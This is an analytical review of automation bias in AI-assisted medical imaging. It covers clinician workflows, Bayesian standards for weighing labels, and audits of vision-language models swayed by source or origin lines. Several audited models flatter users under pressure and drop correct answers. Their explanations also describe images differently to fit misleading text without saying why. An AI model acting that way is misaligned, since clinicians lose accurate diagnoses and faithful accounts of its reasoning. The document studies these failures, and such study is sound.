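# Automation bias in AI-assisted medical imaging: do labels about AI or hospital origin sway clinicians as they sway models?

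## How clinicians read images with AI, and what counts as bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion more than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. Researchers named it in the 1990s, in work on aircraft cockpits. It is now a practical concern in medical imaging, where software marks suspicious areas on scans, reorders the queue of cases and drafts parts of the report. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had more than 1,400 entries (Elnaeem, 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*). Radiology accounts for more of them than any other specialty.

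Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in vision-language models, which take an image and text together and answer in text. In *Text Over Image*, the models often changed their verdict on an unchanged medical image when one accompanying line named a different origin for it, such as a hospital or an AI editing tool. Clinicians see such lines too, and whether they are swayed depends partly on where the lines appear in their ordinary work. Whether being swayed is a mistake depends on how much the line should change a sensible reader's judgment.

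### From scan to signed report

*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes one working arrangement for CT. The scanner sends the study to the hospital's image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system). After the technologist completes the study, the archive sends it to a cloud AI server, which selects the algorithms, if any, that suit each series of images. The algorithms produce image overlays and a structured file of summary results. The overlays are stored with the study in the archive, where the radiologist checks them. The summary results go to the reporting software, where a dictation macro inserts them into the report.

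Many hospitals have a clumsier setup. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* notes that most of the common tools for detecting disease show their findings in a separate window, and the radiologist then adds them to the report by hand. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* covers software that moves urgent examinations up the worklist, so a reader may know before opening a study that the software flagged the case as urgent. At the reporting stage, *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* describes tools that fill in report templates from the imaging findings and the radiologist's input.

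A human still signs the report when AI helps read the image. In the United States, the interpreting physician signs the definitive report, while in the United Kingdom, suitably qualified sonographers, the specialists who perform ultrasound scans, can issue some reports on their own authority. Elnaeem found no framework that transfers any accountability for the report to software.

How to record the radiologist's opinion of an AI finding is less settled. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), a specification from a body that works out how hospital systems should exchange data, left recording whether a finding was accepted or rejected to future work. It also left open whether a rejected result should stay in the patient's record. Slides from IHE Europe (2025) describe one workflow with a separate step for assessing AI findings before sign-off and another without it. Without that step, a signed report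 that agrees with the AI doesn't show whether the radiologist saw the abnormality independently or relied on the software.

### Suggestions, their sources, and the origin of the image

An AI suggestion is a finding, category, mark or draft text about an image that an AI system shows, or supposedly shows, to a reader. Examples include an outline around a nodule, an "urgent" tag on the worklist and a pre-written sentence in the report. An advice-source label identifies who produced the suggestion, such as a named algorithm or an experienced radiologist. An experimenter can change this label while keeping the suggestion identical. An origin label identifies where the image came from or how it was processed, and contains no opinion about the patient.

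Clinicians do not always see a label identifying the source of advice, even when one exists. IHE notes that some AI result files look the same as files of the same type from an MR scanner. Fields naming the equipment can identify the algorithm, but the viewing software has to display them.

Origin labels are an ordinary part of medical imaging. The American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine expects every stored ultrasound image to carry the facility's name, the patient's identifiers and the date. For CT, *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that archives use a series' description to recognise when deep-learning software reconstructed it, and show that series beside the conventional version.

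*Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) introduced an optional field in DICOM, the standard that governs medical image files, to mark with YES or NO whether content was made artificially rather than acquired from a patient. The field exists mainly to prevent confusion over data for training and testing. Its drafters say it will not stop someone from slipping a synthetic scan into a record to mislead, since that person would ignore the flag.

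Readers can therefore learn very little from the word "AI" in a label alone. DICOM has one equipment code for machines that synthesise data and another for machines that process existing data, and its examples of the second include software that applies an AI model. A real patient's scan can correctly carry the processing code.

### Diagnosis and authenticity

Chiu and colleagues asked their models only to judge authenticity, meaning whether an image was real or synthetic, and not to diagnose the patient. They began with real chest X-rays and close-up skin images, had an image-editing model alter each one to show a different diagnosis, and kept an edit only if a second model and then a clinician found it plausible. A synthetic image may therefore show a convincing disease even when the original shows none. A reader can be right about the disease and wrong about whether the image is real,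 or the reverse.

The same label can be relevant to both authenticity and diagnosis, but in different ways. "Edited by AI" is direct evidence about whether a scan is authentic and indirect evidence about the diagnosis. If an editing tool may have added the shadow on the lung, the shadow is weaker evidence about the patient. The name of a hospital might shift a diagnosis slightly if that hospital sees unusual patients. A result about authenticity, in models or in people, therefore does not necessarily hold for diagnosis, since a radiologist could grow suspicious of a scan and still describe the shadow in the same words.

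### Automation bias and its neighbours

The term "automation bias" was in use by 1996, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues wrote about automated aids in aviation in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes a later definition by Mosier's group that describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition includes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

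Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Students with the aid therefore caught 59% of the six, but the report's discussion gives 65%, which does not match its mean.) The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92.

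The students with the aid still did better across all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it, so a tool can cause new errors and still be worth having. Students also didn't follow the aid because they overestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94%.

Skitka then tested whether this was a bias. Seventy other students read about an aircraft in which the flight computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. They were told how reliable each source was, for example 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges, and chose which engine the pilot should shut down. Over 18 such choices, the students on average showed no preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people made commission errors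 in the simulator because they didn't check the gauges, not because they checked them and discounted the readings. That seems fair, though stating the percentages makes the right answer easy to find. Radiologists rarely get such figures. IHE didn't standardise confidence values for AI findings because clinicians hadn't yet agreed on what the values should mean, and it reported that some users misread fine-grained scores.

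*Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which summarises a joint statement by European and North American societies, applies the terms "commission error" and "omission error" to AI tools and suggests that fast reading makes omission errors more likely. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a news report on an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions lowered radiologists' accuracy, later used the terms more loosely. It treats a commission error as a false positive (calling a normal mammogram malignant) and an omission error as a false negative (calling a malignant one normal). These are different distinctions, because a radiologist who accepts an AI system's benign grade for an obviously suspicious mass makes a commission error that produces a false negative.

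Anchoring is broader than automation bias, because the first opinion a person receives can sway their later judgment whether it came from a colleague or a machine. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, a veterinary paper, describes readers who miss a finding because they relied on an earlier radiologist's report, and relays advice to open old reports only after forming a view of the new images. An experiment in which readers shift towards a wrong AI suggestion may therefore have found only anchoring. To attribute the effect to AI, researchers need to test the same suggestion when it is presented as a human's.

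Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. Readers with this bias give advice from a machine less weight than they would give the same advice from a person. Both biases can occur in one clinic, even in the same reader on different days, and averaging over readers may hide them.

### Ability and willingness to say yes

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of non-cases that the reader calls negative. When readers judge whether an image is authentic, "positive" here means synthetic. In an example with invented counts, a reader judges 100 synthetic and 100 authentic images, first with no label and then with "edited by AI" on every image.

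| Condition | Synthetic images judged synthetic | Authentic images judged authentic | Sensitivity | Specificity | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 60% | 90% | 150 of 200 |
| "Edited by AI" on every image | 84 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 84% | 70% | 154 of 200 |

The label raised sensitivity sharply by making readers more willing to say "synthetic". It cannot have helped them tell the images apart, because every image carried it. Instead, it shifted their decision criterion, the amount of evidence a reader needs before answering "synthetic". In the usual statistical model, the evidence from each kind of image follows a bell curve. The two curves here are about 1.5 standard deviations apart in both rows, so readers' ability to tell the images apart was about the same. The total number of correct answers hardly changes, so a study that reports only overall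 accuracy could miss the shift.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI-supported reading had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for standard reading, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. This suggests a gain in ability, because a looser criterion alone would also have increased false alarms. Chiu and colleagues saw the pattern in the table in many of their models. When images carried an explicit AI-editing label, those models caught more fakes but also judged more genuine images to be fake.

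### When it is right to follow a label

Movement is not yet bias. A label can be good evidence, and a reader who ignored it would be making a mistake too. Bayes' rule gives the standard:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the image × likelihood ratio of the label

The prior odds are the odds that an image is synthetic before anyone looks at it or its label. A likelihood ratio is how many times as often a piece of evidence occurs with synthetic images as with authentic ones. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help tell the two apart.

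When synthetic images are rare, an image with a label much more common on synthetic images can still be more likely authentic than synthetic. If one image in a hundred is synthetic and the label is 50 times more common on synthetic images than on authentic ones, the label raises the odds that an image is synthetic from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34% before considering the image itself. For example, among 10,000 images, 100 are synthetic. If half of those and 1% of the 9,900 authentic images carry the label, 149 images carry it, and 50 of them are synthetic.

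The reader then uses the image itself to update the probability that the scan is synthetic. If its texture and anatomy are ten times more typical of authentic scans, the probability falls from 34% to about 5%. If they are four times more typical of synthetic scans, it rises to 67%. A reader is biased if the label moves their estimate further than its reliability supports, for example from 1% to near certainty instead of to 34%.

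A changed verdict does not show whether a reader is biased either, because the right verdict also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a synthetic image is four times as bad as calling a real one synthetic, it makes sense to call an image synthetic whenever the probability that it is synthetic exceeds 20%, and the label in the example justifies doing so.

The multiplication also assumes that the image and label are independent evidence once the truth is fixed. Suppose a model classifies a scan as fake largely because of a line in its metadata, and a clinician then reads both that line and the model's classification. Treating the two as independent evidence would count the metadata line twice.

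The same arithmetic applies to advice about a diagnosis. A positive suggestion from an AI system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of disease from 10% to 50%. A reader who stops at 25% because the advice came from a machine shows algorithm aversion, and one who goes to 75% shows automation bias. Sánchez similarly contrasts treating the output as one piece of evidence with deferring to it in every disagreement.

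This standard is hard to apply to experiments. Chiu and colleagues put each label on both genuine and edited images, so within their test it carried no information and justified no movement. But half the images were fakes, and the models were told to weigh all the available evidence. Anyone who took the label at face value, with even prior odds and a likelihood ratio of 50, would have reached a probability of 98%. The "AI-preprocessed" label in Chiu's study is a better test of bias, because software routinely processes genuine scans. The students in Skitka's simulator knew that their gauges were never wrong, so each commission error was clearly a mistake. Clinicians reading mammograms have no infallible source to check against.

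The first question for clinicians is whether the label alone changes their judgment of the same image. If it does, calling the change a bias also requires measuring how reliable the label was and what the clinicians had been given reason to believe about it.

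## Audits of models: one line of text, the same image

Researchers can test this more easily on models than on people, because a model can judge the same image repeatedly without remembering its earlier answers. Chiu and colleagues tested 17 vision-language models this way in an audit published in June 2026 as *Beyond Visual Forensics*. They then extended the audit with another label and a method for repairing the verdicts.

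### Five versions of each case

Five of the models were medical (two sizes of MedGemma, two of Lingshu, and HuatuoGPT-Vision). Five were general-purpose models with open weights, and five were commercial (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and three versions of Gemini). The remaining two, FakeVLM and FakeShield, were detectors for non-medical synthetic images.

The images came from two public collections, NIH-CXR14 (chest X-rays) and ISIC2019 (close-up skin images), and from PediCXR, a private set of children's chest X-rays. Chiu and colleagues added the private set because some models might have already seen the public test images. They kept 500 images from each public collection and 200 from the private one, and paired each with a copy edited by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana), for a total of 2,400 images. When the checking model rejected an edit, the editor tried again with revised instructions,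 up to five rounds, so the final set leans towards fakes that this editor makes well.

Each model judged every image in five conditions:

- the image alone
- the image with a basic record of the patient's demographics and diagnosis
- the same record with the line "Source: Hospital"
- the same record with "Source: AI-preprocessed"
- the same record with "Source: Edited by Nano Banana (AI Editing Technique)"

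For an edited image, the record gave the diagnosis the editor had added, so the record matched the image. The most important comparison is between the basic record and the same record with a Source line, because only that line differs.

The prompt asked for a checklist of five visual features (texture, noise, edges, anatomy and colour) and then for any contradictions between image and record. The model then gave a final answer, real or fake, based on all the evidence, followed by a separate verdict based on the image alone.

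### The explicit AI label

With the basic record, most models correctly accepted the genuine images. The "Edited by Nano Banana" label lowered their accuracy on those images by an average of 61.1 percentage points. On the 500 genuine adult chest X-rays, MedGemma-27B's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 0.0%. The smaller MedGemma-4B fell from 100.0% to 7.6%, and the Gemini models fell to nearly zero.

Larger models were not reliably more robust to the label. Qwen3-VL-32B's performance collapsed on all three collections, while the 8-billion-parameter version held up much better. In the InternVL family, however, the larger model was more robust on X-rays. FakeVLM was fairly robust to the label, but it was poor at detecting medical fakes to begin with.

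The same label raised detection of edited images by 59.4 to 63.6 points, depending on the collection, but lowered accuracy on genuine images by 55.7 to 66.1 points. The models were therefore calling both kinds of image "fake" more often, by about the same amount. A test that used only edited images would have made them seem much better at spotting fakes.

In any collection, the difference between the rates at which the models called edited and genuine images fake could have changed by at most about 8 points on average, even if the largest rise in accuracy on edited images coincided with the smallest fall in accuracy on genuine ones. The models' threshold for calling an image fake shifted substantially, with little change in their ability to distinguish edited images from genuine ones.

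That holds for the average, but individual models could do worse. Once MedGemma-27B had rejected every genuine chest X-ray, it could no longer tell them from the fakes. Many of the models had little ability to tell them apart to begin with.

The label "AI-preprocessed" shifted verdicts in the same direction but less strongly. It clearly lowered average accuracy on genuine adult chest X-rays, and it raised detection of fakes in all three collections.

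### The hospital label

The hospital label hardly changed average accuracy. Most models already accepted nearly all the genuine images, so the label could improve accuracy on those only slightly. On the fakes, its average effect on detection was near zero in two collections and slightly negative in PediCXR. Yet between 45.9% and 74.7% of initially correct verdicts on fakes became wrong with the label (the harmful flip rate).

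Both results are possible because the models had caught so few fakes to begin with. Gemini-3-Flash detected 19% of the 200 edited pediatric X-rays with the basic record and 12% with the hospital label, or 38 and then 24. The loss of 14 is 7% of all the fakes but 37% of the ones it had caught. (Its harmful flip rate is higher still if it also caught some new fakes under the hospital label, because the net loss hides such exchanges.)

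In a more extreme hypothetical case, a model that detects five of 500 fakes and then misses three of those five would have a harmful flip rate of 60%, while its detection rate would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. Chiu and colleagues averaged the flip rate over models, so this model would count as much as one that detected hundreds of fakes.

Some of the flips may also be due to chance. The models ran at their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, and none of the five conditions repeats the same record to measure how often a verdict changes by chance. A model that catches a fake by luck will probably miss it next time, whatever the label. The range of 45.9% to 74.7% therefore probably overstates the label's effect. Chance is a weaker explanation for the net loss in Gemini-3-Flash, since random changes should roughly cancel out.

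Hospital origin misled medical AI well before models took text records as input. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, found that image classifiers could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the hospitals, so recognising the hospital helped a classifier predict pneumonia there without helping it detect signs of the disease in the lungs. The cue was in the image itself, so deleting a line of text would not have removed it.

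### Whether the label changed the description of the image

A model might describe an image as genuine but call it fake because of the label, or the label might change the description itself. Chiu and colleagues looked for both among the verdicts that a label had turned from right to wrong. Their verdict split rate is the share of these verdicts in which the final answer disagreed with the image-only verdict. Their reasoning rewrite rate is the share in which at least one of the five checklist items changed its support for "real" or "fake".

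On genuine images, the general and commercial models more often changed their final answer to "fake" while their image-only verdict stayed "real". In the medical models, both verdicts more often changed to "fake". Within the same family, larger models tended to show the first pattern more and the second less than smaller models did.

A split lets anyone who reads the full output see that the model found nothing wrong with the picture, but a rewritten checklist gives visual reasons for a verdict that came from the label. The image-only verdict is not fully independent, because the model produces it only after reading the record and giving its final answer. Chiu and colleagues point out that the split rate may therefore understate how much the final answers differed from what the models would have concluded from the image alone.

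### Repairing the verdicts

Chiu and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore the Source line in cases where the label had made a correct verdict wrong, but this mostly failed. The line is still in the input when the model answers, so the instruction works only if the model can discount text it has already processed.

Their own method, called SAVC, takes the line out. It has four stages:

1. A second model, GPT-5-mini, looks through the record for fields that might act as shortcuts to the answer.
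2. The original model judges the case again with the suspect field neutralised. If the verdict changes, the system counts the field as a confirmed shortcut.
3. The original model judges the image with no record at all, with a confidence rating.
4. The system uses this image-only verdict if it has not confirmed a shortcut, or if the confidence is high. Otherwise it uses the verdict from the cleaned record.

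| Model and label | Collection | Cases the label had spoiled | Correct when told to ignore the label | Correct from the image alone | Correct with SAVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, "Edited by Nano Banana" | NIH-CXR14 | 488 | 17.2% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| | ISIC2019 | 500 | 1.8% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| | PediCXR | 198 | 28.3% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, "AI-preprocessed" | NIH-CXR14 | 44 | 11.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
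| | ISIC2019 | 93 | 15.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | PediCXR | 86 | 51.2% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

This was an easy test. It included only cases where the label had made the model answer wrongly, so accuracy before the repair was zero by construction. MedGemma-27B's 488 adult chest X-rays must all have been genuine, since the label had made it misjudge exactly 488 genuine ones. A program that always answered "real" would have scored 100% on them.

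The test left out every case in which the label had helped. SAVC removes a confirmed shortcut even when it leads to the right answer, so a model that can't detect fakes from the image alone would miss them again. For Lingshu-7B, the method did no better than withholding the record.

The second stage confirmed the Source line as a shortcut in at least 94% of MedGemma-27B's cases but in fewer than 20% of Lingshu-7B's. The lower figure is puzzling, because all of Lingshu-7B's cases had gone wrong when Chiu and colleagues added the line, so one would expect neutralising it to reverse most of them. They attribute this to the subtlety of the "AI-preprocessed" label. Alternatively, many of the original flips may have been random, or a neutralised field may still affect the model in a way that a missing field doesn't.

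*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to social pressure. Its method filters out cues that carry no medical evidence before the model answers. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user even when the user is wrong.

### Is it a mistake to believe the label?

Chiu and colleagues attached every label to both genuine and edited images. By the Bayesian standard, a model that had reason to trust "Edited by Nano Banana" could sensibly answer "fake" even when the image looked perfect, since a good fake also looks perfect. The 0.0% score would then mainly reflect the false labels on those images.

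The rewritten checklists are harder to justify because an image's noise and texture don't depend on its record. A checklist that changes to count against a genuine image because of the label is wrong, even if the label is usually reliable.

A forger sending a fake scan to an insurer would never use the explicit label. They would label the scan "Hospital", which had little average effect because most models missed the fakes anyway. The explicit label is harmful when someone mistakenly attaches it to a genuine scan. Chiu and colleagues give the example of a legitimate insurance claim that triggers a long investigation and delays treatment. They made the labels deliberately strong to find an upper bound, so the 61-point fall is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary hospital records.

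### The same words from different sources

The label "Edited by Nano Banana" nearly answers the question Chiu and colleagues asked, whereas an advice-source label identifies only who made a claim. Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested advice-source labels on questions about the content of radiology images and kept the wording of the claim identical.

They tested two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD, a public set of questions that clinicians wrote about radiology images. Their main results come from the closed questions, which mostly have yes-or-no answers. Each model first answered and gave its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as whether a mass was present, so that the text implied a different answer. The model then received the same image and question again, with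 the altered text under one of four headings. The table shows how often its answer changed from the one it gave with its original reasoning.

| Heading on the altered text | LLaVA-Med (463 questions) | MedGemma-4B (388 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

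Most of the effect came from the altered content. In a related test, paraphrases that changed no clinical detail flipped only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's. The writer's seniority mattered much less. The gap between the senior radiologist and the student was 1.5 points in LLaVA-Med, which could be chance, and 3.6 points in MedGemma, which is small but statistically significant.

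When the heading named a senior radiologist instead of "Evidence", LLaVA-Med's rate fell from 38.0% to 26.8%, which is more than half of its 20-point spread. Bhowal and colleagues attribute the whole spread to the "own earlier finding" heading, but their numbers don't quite support this. LLaVA-Med gave a radiologist's note less weight than the same text with no author, which is the opposite of deference to authority.

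The paper's title refers to a much larger effect. When Bhowal and colleagues inserted the altered reasoning into LLaVA-Med's output, as though the model had just generated it, the model gave the answer it implied 73.5% of the time. When a heading described the same text as the model's own earlier finding, the model gave that answer 16.0% of the time. For MedGemma, the figures were 61.6% and 45.9%.

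Both audits tested MedGemma-4B. In Chiu's audit, adding one line about origin lowered its score on genuine chest X-rays by 92 points. In Bhowal's, switching from student to senior radiologist changed 3.6% of its answers. The choice of models is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

A better explanation is that Chiu's explicit label supplied the answer, whereas Bhowal's heading could only make an answer already given in the note more or less convincing. In the diagnostic task, MedGemma, at least, also had more visual evidence to weigh against the text. It answered 80.8% of the yes/no questions correctly from the image, while many of Chiu's models could barely detect fakes visually. LLaVA-Med, at 57.2%, was not far above guessing. Chiu's prompt also told the models to look for conflicts between image and record, which may have drawn more attention to the Source line.

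In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) found a larger effect of authority outside medicine by changing only a heading. Dessai showed three commercial models pictures of worksheets with questions about everyday trade-offs. Each worksheet presented the answer the model had favoured in earlier trials as a student's, and a card beside it gave a competing answer. With the heading "Alternative answer", the models chose the competing answer 5.4% of the time. "Teacher review" raised this by 6.9 percentage points and "official answer key" by 19.5, while peer review had no clear effect.

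The prompt had instructed the models to ignore all such annotations, explicitly including answer keys, so this is further evidence that such instructions are weak. Dessai wrote the questions so that both answers were defensible, which means the models weren't necessarily wrong. An official key, like an "edited" label, comes close to stating the answer, and it had a far greater effect than a peer's opinion.

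Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, report a much bigger difference in medical imaging, though they changed more than the source. Four Claude models answered 20 yes/no radiology questions from the image, then received a false finding either from an analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases after the tool's finding and in 10 of 13 after the one attributed to a radiologist. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 83.3% and 88.9% of cases, respectively.

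The models received the tool's finding as structured data, and only if they called the tool, while the radiologist's finding was written in prose in the user's message. The models may have been discounting tool output, or agreeing with the user, rather than responding to the word "radiologist". The sample is also tiny, as Roy and colleagues stopped after 20 of the 251 questions they had planned.

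Most usefully, they found that when the models gave up a correct answer, the explanations almost never mentioned that the new finding conflicted with it. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had "a normal upward dome/convex contour". After the false report, it described "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" in the same image. As with the rewritten checklists in Chiu's audit, a later reader would have no hint that the second description came from the text.

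### Text against image in diagnosis

Text can outweigh the image in a model's diagnosis, even without a source label. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal using the image and accompanying clinical text. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% when they swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, but only to 82% when they swapped the image instead.

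GPT-5 may have followed the text over the X-rays because the text was the better guide in the original cases, where the model scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. A model that relied completely on the text would score 83% with matching text and about 17% with swapped text, and GPT-5's scores were almost exactly these. GPT-5 was also good at disregarding irrelevant text. Adding five unrelated earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered its accuracy only from 86% to 84%, while the older LLaVA 1.5 dropped from 79% to 66%.

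In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested ten models on 240 chest X-rays, with accurate and misleading versions of the accompanying notes and reports. GPT-5.5 chose the right finding from 12 options in 30.4% of cases when it had only the image. An accurate preliminary note raised this to 70.8%, and a misleading one lowered it to 10.8%.

Across the ten models, when misleading text overturned a correct answer, the new answer matched the one the text implied 74.6% of the time. Misleading visual context, such as another patient's earlier X-ray, also overturned many answers, but only 17.6% of the new ones matched what it implied. These percentages rest on few cases because the models got so few answers right without text. GPT-5.5 had only about 73 correct answers that could be overturned.

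*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a hospital label in diagnosis. The researchers gave 24 models 2,122 medical images with prompts that suggested a wrong diagnosis. One of the nine types of prompt appealed to patients' trust in hospitals in developed regions. GPT-4.1 gave the suggested wrong answer to 65.7% of these prompts, compared with 59.2% across all nine types. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 54.9% and 46.0%.

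The hospital's reputation may have added to the effect, but this design can't isolate it. The prompts differed in wording as well as source, and Yuan and colleagues kept only prompts that had swayed models in preliminary trials. Their rates also include wrong answers that a model would have given without any suggestion, and the models are now old.

Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, told models that the misleading evidence itself was synthetic. They tested four small open models on 400 yes/no radiology questions. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user argued for the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached an image of a fabricated prescription that supported the wrong answer.

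The prescription had opposite effects on two models from the same family. Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 45.9% of its correct answers when a user simply insisted, and 89.6% when the prescription was added. Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 77.7% of its correct answers when a user claimed the backing of specialists, but 50.9% when the prescription was added. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription as evidence while still holding the right answer, but in 40% of those it later gave that answer up.

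Telling the models that the documents were synthetic also had no consistent effect. Under the specialist script without a prescription, it reduced the share of correct answers that Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned from 77.8% to 47.3%. With the insistent user and the forged prescription, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share from 89.4% to 99.6%. The same statement also said that no answer would affect real care, so Ahmed and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two messages.

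## Experiments that change only who is said to have given the advice

Bhowal and colleagues put the same altered note under different headings and counted how often a model changed its answer. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on physicians. They gave the physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a radiologist. Human experts had written all the advice, so the comparison separates a response to the AI label from ordinary anchoring on any advice.

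### CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson

The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them. Each reviewed the same eight cases online, with a short clinical history and a viewer with standard tools such as zoom. Every case came with advice, consisting of findings and a primary diagnosis. The advice was accurate in six cases, selected at random for each person, and wrong but plausible in the other two, where false findings supported the wrong diagnosis.

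The supposed adviser was either "CHEST-AI", a well-trained deep-learning model, or "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Each participant saw only one name, because Gaube and colleagues worried that people who saw both would adjust their ratings to fit their general views on AI. The study described both advisers as performing on par with experts in the field. By the Bayesian standard, two advisers with the same sensitivity and specificity deserve the same weight, so participants who believed the descriptions had no reason to treat the AI's advice differently from the radiologist's.

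For each case, participants answered four questions on seven-point scales: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the adviser, and whether they would consult that adviser again. The average of these answers was the advice's quality rating. Participants then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and typed in another. Gaube and colleagues counted every rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the participant typed instead. "Accuracy" in those cases therefore measures how often physicians rejected bad advice, and they may have found the right diagnosis less often.

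Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when it carried the AI label. The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Gaube and colleagues concluded that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion. But the standard errors are 0.15 and 0.16, so the two estimates could easily differ by chance, and the experiment doesn't establish that radiologists were more averse than the other physicians.

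The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists did 40.10% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 37.53% better. These appear to be percentage points, since radiologists were right about 90% of the time with accurate advice and 50% with inaccurate advice. The label did not significantly change this gap.

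| Response to the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28.26% | 17.32% |
| Rejected one and followed the other | 44.20% | 40.94% |
| Followed both | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| Wrong advice followed, over all cases | 49.6% | 62.2% |

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who followed both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible". But with only two pieces each, many physicians would follow both by chance. If every radiologist had followed each piece with a probability of one half, 25% would have followed both and 25% neither, which is close to what happened. The table is good evidence that physicians often follow wrong advice, but weak evidence that some are reliably gullible and others reliably critical. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, such as experience or attitude to AI, significantly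 predicted who was susceptible.

The experiment had no group without advice, so part of the 40-point gap is the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Still, it seems very unlikely that half of the radiologists' answers would have matched these particular wrong diagnoses without the suggestion. Physicians followed wrong advice especially often in two cases that test places where readers often overlook disease, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. They seem to have had some sense that they might be wrong, since both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones.

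### How large a label effect could have gone unnoticed

A non-significant result can mean that the label has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. For the radiologists' diagnoses, Gaube and colleagues report a label coefficient of 0.32 with a standard error of 0.24, which gives a 95% interval of 0.32 ± 1.96 × 0.24, or −0.15 to 0.79. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms of odds ratios, so the interval corresponds to an odds ratio between about 0.86 and 2.2. The effect of changing the label could therefore be anything from a 14% cut in the odds to more than a doubling.

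Gaube and colleagues don't state in the article which label the 0.32 favours, and readers can't work it out from the signs of the coefficients. Accurate advice improved both ratings and diagnoses, but the coefficient for accuracy is −1.00 in the table of ratings and +2.39 in the table of diagnoses, so some part of the coding must have changed between the two.

The 0.32 probably describes only the cases with correct advice. The model allows the label to have different effects on correct and wrong advice, and with the usual zero-and-one coding, the label's own coefficient applies to whichever kind is coded as zero. The standard errors suggest that correct advice was coded as zero. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the label's standard error is 0.18, which is about what their 762 answers to correct advice would produce. Their 254 answers to wrong advice would produce a standard error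 nearer 0.25.

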